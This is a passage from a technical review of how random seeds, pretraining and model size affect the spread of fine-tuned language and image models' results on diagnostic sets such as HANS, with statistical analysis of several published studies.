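share of examples on which one run is right and the other wrong = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p).

This gives 6.5% for BERT and 8.9% for RoBERTa. It also matches another of Diender's measures. Of the errors that at least one of two runs made, both runs made about two thirds for BERT and one half for RoBERTa.

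RoBERTa's runs disagreed more on MNLI, even though they made fewer errors. The disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate for RoBERTa and two fifths for BERT. Diender argues that BERT's runs made the same mistakes because they relied on the same misleading patterns in the training data, while RoBERTa's runs relied on those patterns less, so their remaining errors had less in common. On this view, better pretraining can make runs disagree more on ordinary data because it removes an error they all shared.

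Kappa is misleading when runs are almost always right, because a few scattered mistakes are enough to bring it close to zero. On HANS pairs where the subsequence shortcut gives the right answer, kappa was 0.72 for BERT and only 0.11 for RoBERTa, which Diender calls slight agreement. But both models averaged about 99.4% accuracy on these pairs. At that accuracy, two runs would agree on 98.8% of pairs by chance, and the kappas correspond to disagreement on about 0.3% of pairs for BERT and 1.1% for RoBERTa.

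Where the shortcuts fail, kappa was higher for RoBERTa than for BERT on the subsequence pairs (0.88 against 0.75) and the constituent pairs (0.87 against 0.57), but almost the same on the lexical-overlap pairs (0.63 against 0.65). Two RoBERTa runs would then disagree on about 16% of the lexical-overlap pairs and two BERT runs on about 14%, even though RoBERTa's scores varied much less on most of them. Runs with similar scores would therefore be failing on different sentences.

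But these HANS kappas are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. For RoBERTa on the constituent pairs, a kappa of 0.87 implies that two runs disagree on about 5% of examples, but the differences between their scores on each sentence type should alone produce disagreement on 6% or 7%. The fall in the spread of scores is therefore better established than any change in per-example disagreement on HANS.

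### Is pretraining responsible?

McCoy and colleagues trained the BERT models with Google's original code, while Diender trained the RoBERTa models with a new script built on a widely used software library. Both trained for three passes over MNLI, and Diender kept the other settings in line with the earlier study. The RoBERTa runs also used more than one type of graphics processor. Diender suggests this could have made them look less consistent than they are, in which case the measured fall in spread is too small. The effect is probably small, since changing the seed already changes the course of each run.

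The length of fine-tuning may matter more. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that models need longer fine-tuning to do well on HANS, although the extra training barely changes the larger models' MNLI scores. After three passes, RoBERTa could have been further along than BERT. The same study found that RoBERTa-base generalised to HANS more consistently than BERT-large, so RoBERTa's advantage doesn't depend on having more parameters. But it notes that this particular RoBERTa might have turned out better than this particular BERT by chance.

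Each comparison used only one pretrained copy of each model, so the differences between models may partly reflect the pretraining seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. On HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of examples if they came from the same pretrained copy and on 81.9% if they came from different ones. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

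Averaged over all fifteen types, Diender's RoBERTa models scored about 39% and the BERT models about 15%. The gap of 23 or 24 points is larger than that range, so a lucky pretraining seed is unlikely to explain all of RoBERTa's higher mean. Nobody has shown that the same is true of its smaller spread. Testing that would take several copies of RoBERTa pretrained with different seeds.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined a separate set of RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. They measured the MNLI loss at points along a straight line between the weights of two runs. A rise in loss along this line, called a barrier, suggests that the two runs ended in different valleys of the loss surface.

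By this measure, the 100 copies of BERT formed two clusters. The larger cluster averaged 30% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. RoBERTa scored higher and showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its runs were about as high as those between BERT's. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may be a sign that a model would benefit from more pretraining.

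This is evidence of the difference in behaviour, but the loss of the clusters can't explain all of the fall in spread. The gap between BERT's two clusters accounts for less than a third of the variance in its scores, and most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster.

Even if pretraining is responsible, the comparison doesn't show which part of it matters, because RoBERTa's pretraining differed from BERT's in more than the amount of text. For example, RoBERTa's pretraining hid different words each time a passage came up.

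### Varying the amount of text

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining text more directly. They pretrained three RoBERTa models from scratch on each of four amounts of text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining data they estimate at about 30 billion words.

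They then fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while the negative examples had neither. A model could therefore learn either a linguistic rule about the main verb or a surface rule about the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The 20 tasks each paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalisation.

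The score was the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those given by the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither.

In further runs, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples that fit only the linguistic rule. A model that needed fewer of these examples to switch to the linguistic rule had a stronger preference for linguistic rules.

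| Pretraining text | Parameters | Share of training examples that must contradict the surface rule before the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | More than 1% (the switch was never complete) |
| 10 million words | 125 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | 125 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
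| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

Only RoBERTa-base often chose the linguistic rule without any contradicting examples, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time, so the preference appears somewhere above a billion words of pretraining data. The models learned to recognise linguistic features with far less pretraining than they needed to prefer them. On control tasks with only one possible rule, most models did nearly perfectly, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble with two of the features.

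The models pretrained on 10 million words or more were all the same size, so size can't explain the shift. RoBERTa-base's pretraining data also included other kinds of text, such as news and web pages, so the last step in the table changes the kind of text as well as the amount.

These results also suggest a reason for the difference between BERT and RoBERTa on HANS. Less than 0.07% of MNLI's training pairs contradict the shortcuts. In the artificial tasks, a model pretrained on 1 billion words needed more than 0.1% of training examples to contradict the shortcut, while RoBERTa-base needed few or none. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, which puts it between these two models. MNLI's few contradicting pairs may therefore have been enough for BERT in some runs but not others, and enough for RoBERTa in all runs on the easier constructions. The tasks are too different for the percentages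 to carry over exactly, but the order of the models is consistent with this explanation.

The study supports the idea of a transition range. With little pretraining, nearly all runs learned the surface rule, so they were consistent but wrong. With RoBERTa-base, some runs learned the surface rule and others the linguistic rule, so more pretraining had made the outcomes less uniform. If the trend continued, still more pretraining would lead most runs to learn the linguistic rule.

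Warstadt and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about fine-tuning seeds, because they never repeated a run with only the seed changed. They made 3,471 fine-tuning runs, 267 for each of 13 pretrained models. For each task and each share of contradicting examples, RoBERTa-base had three runs, which differed in learning rate (the size of the steps in training). Each smaller amount of pretraining text had nine runs, from three pretrained models at three learning rates each. Those three models differed in pretraining seed and in settings such as batch size.

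The pretraining seed alone could produce much of the variation. In experiments with small models, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that this seed accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in generalisation after fine-tuning.

Much of the mixture also came from differences between tasks. RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic rule when the alternative was the presence of "the", while the models in general strongly tended to follow rules based on capitalisation. A model that always follows the linguistic rule on one task and the surface rule on another would produce mixed scores even if the seed had no effect.

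### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning less stable

A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a single model many times from several points in its own pretraining. Sellam and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning five of their BERT models after one million and again after two million pretraining steps. Doubling the pretraining raised mean MNLI accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4%. They compared average scores on ordinary test data, so the results don't show whether runs became more alike on HANS.

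Later work gives some reason to doubt that longer pretraining reduces the spread. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) followed OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through its pretraining. The pretrained model kept improving, but beyond a certain point, copies fine-tuned to follow instructions got worse. The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning destroys more of what it has learned. However, the reported scores are averages over three runs, and a drop in the average doesn't by itself mean that runs differ more.

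In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured divergence between runs directly. They made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Among language models, however, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, leaving the two copies further apart.

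Kwok and colleagues compared runs by their weights, internal signals and loss barriers, which are only indirectly related to scores on a diagnostic set. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa had barriers about as high as BERT's, but they scored higher on HANS and did not form clusters as BERT's did. Longer pretraining could therefore move runs further apart in their weights while bringing their scores on a test like HANS closer together.

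## Does a larger model of the same family vary less?

RoBERTa-base and BERT-base are about the same size, so comparing them shows little about the effect of size. Measuring that effect requires comparing models from a single family, which share a design and a pretraining recipe but differ in the number and width of their layers. BERT-large, for example, has twice as many layers as BERT-base and about three times as many parameters, and Google pretrained both on the same text.

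### Ten seeds for each size

Besides the ten BERT-base runs they tested on HANS, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with ten seeds, along with base and large versions of RoBERTa and of XLNet, a similar model with a different pretraining task. They used the same settings for all of these runs and trained on MNLI and SNLI combined.

To compare models, they divided each model's standard deviation on a test set by the same model's standard deviation on MNLI, and adjusted for the number of examples:

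normalised deviation = (deviation on the test set / deviation on MNLI) × √(examples in the test set / examples in MNLI)

The square root is there because, if runs got each example right or wrong independently, a test set four times as large would have half the spread.

By this measure, HANS scores were much less stable for the larger versions of BERT (18.47, up from 10.95) and XLNet (10.67, up from 6.60), but more stable for the larger RoBERTa (10.27, down from 15.42). However, the measure also rises when a model's MNLI scores become steadier, even if its HANS scores vary as much as before. The raw results show that steadier MNLI scores account for most of the increase in BERT and XLNet.

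| Model | Mean on HANS | Standard deviation on HANS | Standard deviation on MNLI | Normalised deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.31% | 1.51 points | 0.24 points | 10.95 |
| BERT-large | 72.42% | 1.78 points | 0.17 points | 18.47 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.45% | 1.02 points | 0.12 points | 15.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.90% | 0.99 points | 0.17 points | 10.27 |
| XLNet-base | 66.29% | 1.08 points | 0.28 points | 6.60 |
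| XLNet-large | 75.75% | 1.22 points | 0.20 points | 10.67 |

On HANS, the large model's standard deviation was 1.18 times the base model's for BERT, 0.97 times for RoBERTa and 1.13 times for XLNet. With ten runs per model, a ratio has to reach about 2 to be significant, so none of these is. Averaging the three families gives a ratio of about 1.09, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.6 if scores are normally distributed. So the larger models could vary somewhat less or somewhat more than the smaller ones, but they do not vary only half as much.

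The means rose by 3 to 10 points, which changes how much scores can vary. On half of the HANS pairs, the shortcuts give the right answer. If every run got that half entirely right, all the variation would come from the other half, where BERT's mean would be 25% for the base model and 45% for the large one, and the standard deviations would be twice those in the table. The relative spread on that half, for base and large models respectively, would be 0.070 and 0.072 for BERT, 0.041 and 0.040 for RoBERTa, and 0.046 and 0.049 for XLNet. This is very close to what one would expect if size raised only the mean. The assumption is only approximate, since real runs make some mistakes on the easy half too.

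In the table, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base have almost exactly the same mean on HANS, so they have the same room to vary. BERT-large has nearly three times as many parameters, but RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained for longer, had the smaller spread (1.02 points against 1.78). The ratio of 1.7 is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the 30-run comparison of RoBERTa with BERT, in which RoBERTa's pretraining reduced the spread on several sentence types.

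An overall HANS score can also hide changes that cancel out. Better pretraining reduced the spread on swapped sentences and increased it on passives, and a larger model could similarly vary less on some sentence types and more on others without changing the overall spread.

### Where the larger models varied more

Zhou and colleagues tested the same runs on eleven other analysis sets. Including HANS, this gives 36 comparisons between a base model and a large one. The large model had the higher standard deviation in 23 and the lower in 11, with 2 ties. Most of the differences are small, and the comparisons are not independent because all twelve tests use the same ten runs.

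The clearest differences came from a set of altered MNLI pairs that test how a model copes with negation.

| Family | Mean, base → large | Standard deviation, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.4% → 62.3% | 0.65 → 1.55 points |
| RoBERTa | 57.4% → 60.0% | 0.63 → 2.04 points |
| XLNet | 57.2% → 60.5% | 0.56 → 3.25 points |

The spread more than doubled in every family, and for XLNet it rose almost sixfold. The means stayed between 55% and 63%, so the room for variation hardly changed. In 36 comparisons, about two should pass the significance threshold by chance. Four did, and three of those were the negation results, all in the same direction. (The fourth was a fall, from 0.63 to 0.23 points, for XLNet on a set about word meaning, where both sizes scored above 95%.)

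The base models may nearly all have mishandled negation in the same way, while some runs of the large models had begun to handle it better. The spread would then rise with size because the larger models had entered the transition range. We would need the scores of the individual runs to confirm this.

A weak model can vary little across seeds. ESIM, a sentence-comparison model from before BERT, averaged 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, a tenth of BERT-base's. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% with no spread. BERT-base was already past the stage of near-chance accuracy and little spread on HANS, so comparing it with BERT-large could not show the initial rise in spread.

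### Single answers on MNLI

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, examined individual answers rather than total scores. They pretrained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every pretrained copy five times on each of three tasks, including MNLI. This gave them 50 runs per size on each task.

For each test example, they split the error rate into parts. Let c be 1 if a run gets the example right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Since 1 − c is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. So

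error rate = (1 − mean of c)² + variance of c

The first term is the squared bias, which is large when most runs get the example wrong. If 80% of runs are right, for instance, the error rate of 0.20 is the sum of a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Zhong and colleagues then split the variance into a pretraining part, which measures how much average accuracy on the example differs between pretrained copies, and a fine-tuning part, which measures how much runs from the same copy differ.

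| BERT size | Layers | Error rate (sum of the three parts) | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 0.256 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Small | 4 (wider) | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.211 | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Base | 12 | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Large | 24 | 0.161 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 |

Larger models made fewer errors, but their answers depended more on the fine-tuning seed. Fine-tuning variance made up 14% of the error rate for the smallest model and 27% for the largest. Zhong and colleagues found the same rise in fine-tuning variance on the other tasks, and when they measured the probability a model assigned to the correct label instead of whether its answer was right.

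Doubling the fine-tuning variance gives the chance that, of two runs from the same pretrained copy, one is right and the other wrong. This chance rose from 7.2% for BERT-mini to 8.6% for BERT-large. The rise is more surprising because BERT-large has a lower error rate. If the chance had fallen in proportion to the error rate, as disagreement does for calibrated runs, it would have been about 4.5%.

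A possible reason is that a smaller model gets some examples wrong in every run, while a larger model gets them right in only some runs. If an example goes from 0% of runs right to 50%, its squared bias drops from 1 to 0.25 and its variance rises from 0 to 0.25. Its error rate halves, but the model's answer now depends on the seed. This would be the transition range again, at the level of single examples.

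Overall accuracy was still stable, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size. Two fine-tuned copies of one BERT-large differ in this way on about 840 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, but each copy is right on about half of them. If each of the 840 were an independent coin toss, the two totals would typically differ by √840, or 29 examples, which is 0.3 points. The observed spread is about what independent changes would produce, so MNLI accuracy shows almost nothing about how many answers have changed.

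These results are all in-distribution, so they can't show whether larger models vary more on a diagnostic set, where changes in individual answers add up instead of cancelling. The relative effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds may also differ there. For BERT-base on MNLI, starting from different pretrained copies raised disagreement by about a quarter, from 8.5% to 10.6%. In the MultiBERTs study, using different copies raised disagreement by more than half on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail.

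Zhong and colleagues also looked for examples on which the larger model was worse on average over all its runs. One BERT-large run was worse than one BERT-base run on 4.5% of examples, but much of that was seed noise. To measure the noise, they formed two groups of runs with the same mix of the two sizes, so that any difference between the groups had to come from chance. After subtracting this noise, they estimated that BERT-large was worse than BERT-mini on at least 4% of MNLI examples, although it was about 10 points more accurate overall.

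On just under 1% of the examples, BERT-large was highly consistent across seeds but almost always wrong, while BERT-mini was almost always right. One of the researchers checked a sample of these by hand and judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% in the rest of the data, so bad labels explain only part of the effect.

### Three sizes of image classifier

One study of image models allows a comparison of three sizes, rather than two, on unfamiliar data. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models on datasets containing images from several sources or styles, and held one out for testing. On the PACS dataset, for example, they trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object and tested on artworks. They fine-tuned some of the models with three seeds each.

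The table gives the standard deviation on the held-out images, in percentage points, with each family's models ordered from smallest to largest. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. ViT is a transformer, like BERT.

| Family | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → 101 → 152 | 1.32 → 0.94 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.27 → 1.18 | 0.31 → 0.30 → 0.51 | 1.29 → 2.00 → 2.05 |
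| ConvNeXt small → base | 0.15 → 0.38 | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| ViT small → base | 0.08 → 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.48 |

The ResNet results on PACS look like good evidence that size reduces the spread. The standard deviation fell with each increase in model size, while mean accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.2% and then 89.2%. If only the mean had changed, the largest model's standard deviation would have been about 1.1 points, but it was 0.52.

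The other results do not support this reading. On the remaining three datasets, the largest ResNet had the largest spread. On PACS, the larger ConvNeXt and ViT models varied more than the smaller ones. The largest model varied more than the smallest in eight of the twelve combinations of family and dataset, and less in the other four.

With three seeds, the difference between two standard deviations is significant only if one is about six times the other. On PACS, the ResNets' standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.5, which is too little. ViT's rose by a factor of about six, the biggest change in the table, and that is right at the threshold. Naganuma and colleagues ran these repeats to check that seeds did not change the results of their comparison of average accuracies. Three seeds were enough for that, but they are far too few to show how model size affects the spread.

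### Larger models learn sooner

A comparison of sizes also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained models of several sizes on MNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one pass through the data and after six. Each cell shows accuracy first where the shortcut gives the right answer, then where it gives the wrong one.

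| Model | After one pass: shortcut right / wrong | After six passes: shortcut right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 95.1% / 3.8% | 63.7% / 35.3% |
| BERT-medium | 84.6% / 13.4% | 70.8% / 33.7% |
| BERT-base | 97.3% / 3.6% | 62.0% / 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% / 27.6% | 82.6% / 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% / 9.7% | 98.0% / 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% / 81.4% | 99.6% / 92.4% |

After one pass through the data, RoBERTa-large was more than 70 points ahead of RoBERTa-base on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. After six passes, the gap was 16 points. On this test, increasing RoBERTa's size had much the same effect as five more passes. The change was hardly visible in MNLI accuracy, which rose by only 1.2 points for RoBERTa-base between the first pass and the sixth.

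Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the difference between the two figures in each cell of the table, which shrank for every model during training. For the smaller BERT models, though, a smaller difference does not mean they learned the intended rule. After six passes, BERT-base said "entailment" for 62% of the true entailments and 56.5% of the false ones, so its average accuracy was about 53%, close to chance. It relied less on word overlap but had learned little to replace it. BERT-large reached an average accuracy of about 75% and RoBERTa-large 96%.

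Each of these figures is the median of six runs, so it describes typical performance, not the spread. Three runs used one learning rate and three used another, so the runs differed in more than their seed. The median of six scores is the average of the middle two, so two runs could have scored near zero without the table showing it.

They do show why the length of training could reverse a comparison of spreads. The largest possible standard deviation depends on the mean, and at these medians it would be roughly as follows:

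| | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 30 points | 39 points |
| After six passes | 42 points | 27 points |

If relative spread were the same for both sizes and stayed constant during training, the larger model would vary more after one pass and less after six. Two researchers comparing the same pair of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of size if they stopped training at different times.

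The benefit of size also depends on the task. Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases and tested it on pairs of questions that share their words but differ in meaning. After six passes over the training data, RoBERTa-base got 21.9% of these pairs right and RoBERTa-large got 23.9%. A model large enough to stop relying on one shortcut can still rely on a similar one in another task.

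The last experiment by Bandel and colleagues suggests that size and pretraining are hard to separate even within a family. They ranked 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by the probability that three GPT-2 models assigned to them, then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words. On the most probable fifth of the sentences, the large models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% to 8% lower than the base models'. On the least probable fifth, it was 15% to 33% lower. The large models were pretrained on the same text as the base models but had learned more about its rarer patterns. The researchers suggest that this helps large models learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut.

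### Runs that fail to train

Some of the evidence that large models are less stable comes from runs in which training failed. A few failed runs can account for most of the standard deviation and make a large model look unpredictable, even if all its successful runs give similar results.

This is probably what happened when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, the small paraphrase dataset. BERT-large's accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. If its successful runs varied as little as those of BERT-base (a standard deviation of 0.80 points) and each failed run scored 15 points lower, a 2% failure rate would be enough to produce BERT-large's entire observed standard deviation of 2.24 points.

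BERT-large runs that did well on the validation examples also tended to do well on the test examples, so the differences between runs were not just noise from a small test set. BERT-base showed almost no such link. The 15% of its runs that scored best on the validation set beat the average test score by only 0.09 points. Rerunning the training and keeping the best result, as Devlin and colleagues did, is therefore useful for BERT-large on a dataset like this, but nearly pointless for BERT-base.

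Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied the same instability in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. Jordan reports that they suggested three remedies: raising the learning rate gradually at the start (warm-up), training for longer at a lower learning rate, and using bias correction in Adam, the usual training algorithm.

The third remedy needs some explanation. Adam sets the size of each update by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero. With the usual settings, the first keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%, so the second takes much longer to reach its proper level. If the gradient stayed constant, the update at step t would be too large by a factor of

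(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

This factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12 and falls back to 3.2 by step 100. Bias correction rescales both averages so that the factor is always 1.

Warm-up also keeps the first updates small, and a lower learning rate shrinks all of them. These remedies help, which suggests that failed runs come from early updates that are too large and damage the pretrained model before it has learned the task. Jordan's runs were exposed to this problem because they began at the full learning rate without warm-up and lasted only about 690 steps, which left little time to recover. By comparison, a single pass through MNLI takes about 12,000 steps at the batch size Zhou and colleagues used.

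Failed runs can't explain the results on MNLI or HANS. If one of the ten BERT-large runs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had collapsed to guessing, the standard deviation on MNLI would have been more than 15 points, but it was 0.17. If one of Zhong and colleagues' 50 BERT-large runs had collapsed, the standard deviation there would have been about 7 points, but it was 0.2. The larger models in both studies trained successfully, yet in one study they disagreed on more MNLI examples than the smaller models did, and in the other they varied about as much on HANS.

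Some of these runs may have learned MNLI well but "failed" in another sense, by still relying on a shortcut. Excluding them would make any model look consistent, because a diagnostic set is meant to detect exactly these differences between runs.

The spread also doesn't seem to come from stopping runs at an unlucky moment. Scores on HANS fluctuate during training, so for each BERT-base run, Zhou and colleagues selected the saved version that did best on 80% of HANS and scored it on the other 20%. The mean rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

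Excluding failed runs therefore removes the main evidence that larger models are much less stable, which came from small in-distribution datasets, but it provides no evidence that they are more stable. Up to about 350 million parameters, larger language models scored higher on HANS with no measurable fall in spread, and they varied more on the negation test. Short training complicates the comparison because RoBERTa-large stops relying on the overlap shortcut much sooner than RoBERTa-base. A smaller spread would be most likely to appear after long fine-tuning, when RoBERTa-large gets over 90% of the difficult overlap pairs right, but part of any fall would then come from accuracy approaching 100%.

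## Do T5 and instruction-tuned models still differ from seed to seed on new kinds of task data?

T5 and chat models answer in words, so they don't need the randomly initialised output layer that BERT and RoBERTa require for each new task. Their pretrained output layer already scores every word or part of a word that could come next, so a developer can compare the scores for "Yes" and "No" or let the model write out its answer.

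The seed can still affect fine-tuning through data order, dropout and LoRA's starting values. T5 and chat models are also often larger and better pretrained than BERT, so if their runs vary less, the lack of a new, randomly initialised output layer is only one possible reason.

### Does the new layer matter?

Dodge and colleagues found that fixing the new layer's starting values hardly reduced BERT-large's spread across seeds, but they tested on in-distribution data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares types of randomness on data from other sources, where the new layer mattered more.

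The paper builds on a regularity in how accuracy changes between datasets. Across many models, accuracy on unfamiliar data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data, after rescaling both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

For networks trained from scratch, agreement between pairs of runs tends to follow the same line from familiar to new data as accuracy does. For example, if runs that are 90% accurate on familiar data are 75% accurate on new data, then two runs that agree on 90% of familiar examples will agree on about 75% of new ones.

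The researchers checked whether this also holds for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. They varied the new layer's starting values, the order of the data, or which random tenth of the data each run used. The models included CLIP, which is pretrained to match images with captions, and the text generators GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

Only different starting values reliably brought agreement down to the accuracy line. Runs that differed in data order, or even in which tenth of the data they used, agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data. In the example above, two such runs would agree on close to 90% of the new examples while each getting only 75% right, so they would share most of their new mistakes.

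This suggests that models without a new layer should disagree less on unfamiliar data. However, the contrast was sharpest when the researchers froze CLIP and trained only the new layer. They also used agreement to predict accuracy on new data, which works only if the two follow the same line. For frozen CLIP on corrupted photographs, the average error was 15% when the starting values varied and 37% when the data order varied. For fully fine-tuned text models moved from MNLI to SNLI, the errors were 12% and 15%. The new layer therefore matters less when fine-tuning changes the whole model, as it usually does with T5. The study didn't examine how the effect changes with model size, and it tested only on ordinary data from other sources, not on a diagnostic set like HANS.

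### Two groups of runs from one CLIP model

Data order alone may determine whether a run learns a general rule. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. They trained each model on one kind of object and tested it on others, using random closed outlines ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real objects. They repeated each configuration with five seeds.

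The best results came from a CLIP model with 86 million parameters, fine-tuned on squiggles. Its median accuracy was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on three unfamiliar kinds of object. Four of the five runs scored nearly 100% on all four kinds, but the fifth did much worse on the three unfamiliar ones. When a smaller CLIP model with a different architecture was fine-tuned on handwritten characters, three runs scored above 80% on all three unfamiliar kinds and two scored well below that.

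Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the split to data order, which they describe as the only randomness in these runs. But they also added a linear classifier to each model, and its starting weights would be a second source of randomness if they were not fixed. Five runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

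Pretraining had a large effect on the typical run. ConvNeXt-B, an image model about the same size as CLIP but pretrained on labelled photographs, had median scores of only 53% to 55% on the unfamiliar objects after training on squiggles, where chance is 50%. Its architecture also differs from CLIP's, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. CLIP's pretraining was enough for most runs to find the general rule, but not all.

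CLIP's pretrained features didn't contain the rule in a ready-made form either. When Tartaglini and colleagues froze the larger model and trained only a linear classifier on squiggles, the classifier scored 82% on new squiggles but only 51% to 56% on the other objects. The model therefore had to learn the general rule during fine-tuning, so the order of the examples could affect the outcome.

### Scores on familiar tasks

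On in-distribution data, one study appears to show that larger models depend less on the seed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, which read images and answer in text, to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from synthetic cheques. They trained each model three times and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong entries. The relative spreads below are calculated from their rounded figures.

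| Model | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 256 million parameters | 0.719 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| SmolVLM, 500 million | 0.832 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion | 0.903 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 0.983 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The two models under a billion parameters had standard deviations four to five times those of the three larger ones. With three runs per model, two standard deviations must differ by a factor of 6.2 for the difference to be significant, and no pair of models reaches that. Taken together, however, the two small models vary significantly more than the three large ones.

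Several things besides size could explain this. The Qwen models score close to 1, which leaves little room for variation, and their relative spread is only about a third lower than the small models'. Patel and colleagues also changed the training and test images with each seed, so the figures include the effect of different data. They fine-tuned all the weights of the SmolVLM models but used LoRA for Qwen. The smallest model often failed to produce machine-readable output (31% of the time in the main experiment). Each failure counted as missing all four entries, so a small change in the failure rate would move the score noticeably.

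Fine-tuning may explain little of the measured spread for the larger models. Before fine-tuning, their scores on the same three test sets had standard deviations of up to 0.003. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation was 0.002, which is no more than differences between the test images could produce on their own.

A steady score on synthetic cheques also didn't guarantee a good score on cheques from another source. On 400 Indian-style cheques, the score of one copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.983 to 0.593. The model gave the date as "06/05/2024" on every cheque, apparently because all its training examples were from 2024. The 2.2-billion-parameter model's score fell only to 0.788, and both smaller models scored almost zero. Patel and colleagues didn't repeat this test with other seeds, so it's unclear whether another copy of the Qwen model would have learned the same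 shortcut.

Zhou, Savova and Wang covered more tasks but tested only one model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 in-distribution tasks. Stability varied widely between tasks. On a large dataset of paired questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, although two runs still gave different answers to 4% of the pairs. On one version of RTE, the small inference dataset, the standard deviation was 18.2 points around a mean of 69.6%.

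A spread that large probably means that some runs failed to train. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47% would produce almost exactly this mean and standard deviation, and a model would score roughly 47% by always giving the less common answer. The mean on RTE was 84.0% in their other group of tasks, which used different settings. So the figure probably reflects unstable training on a small dataset and doesn't show how runs generalise.

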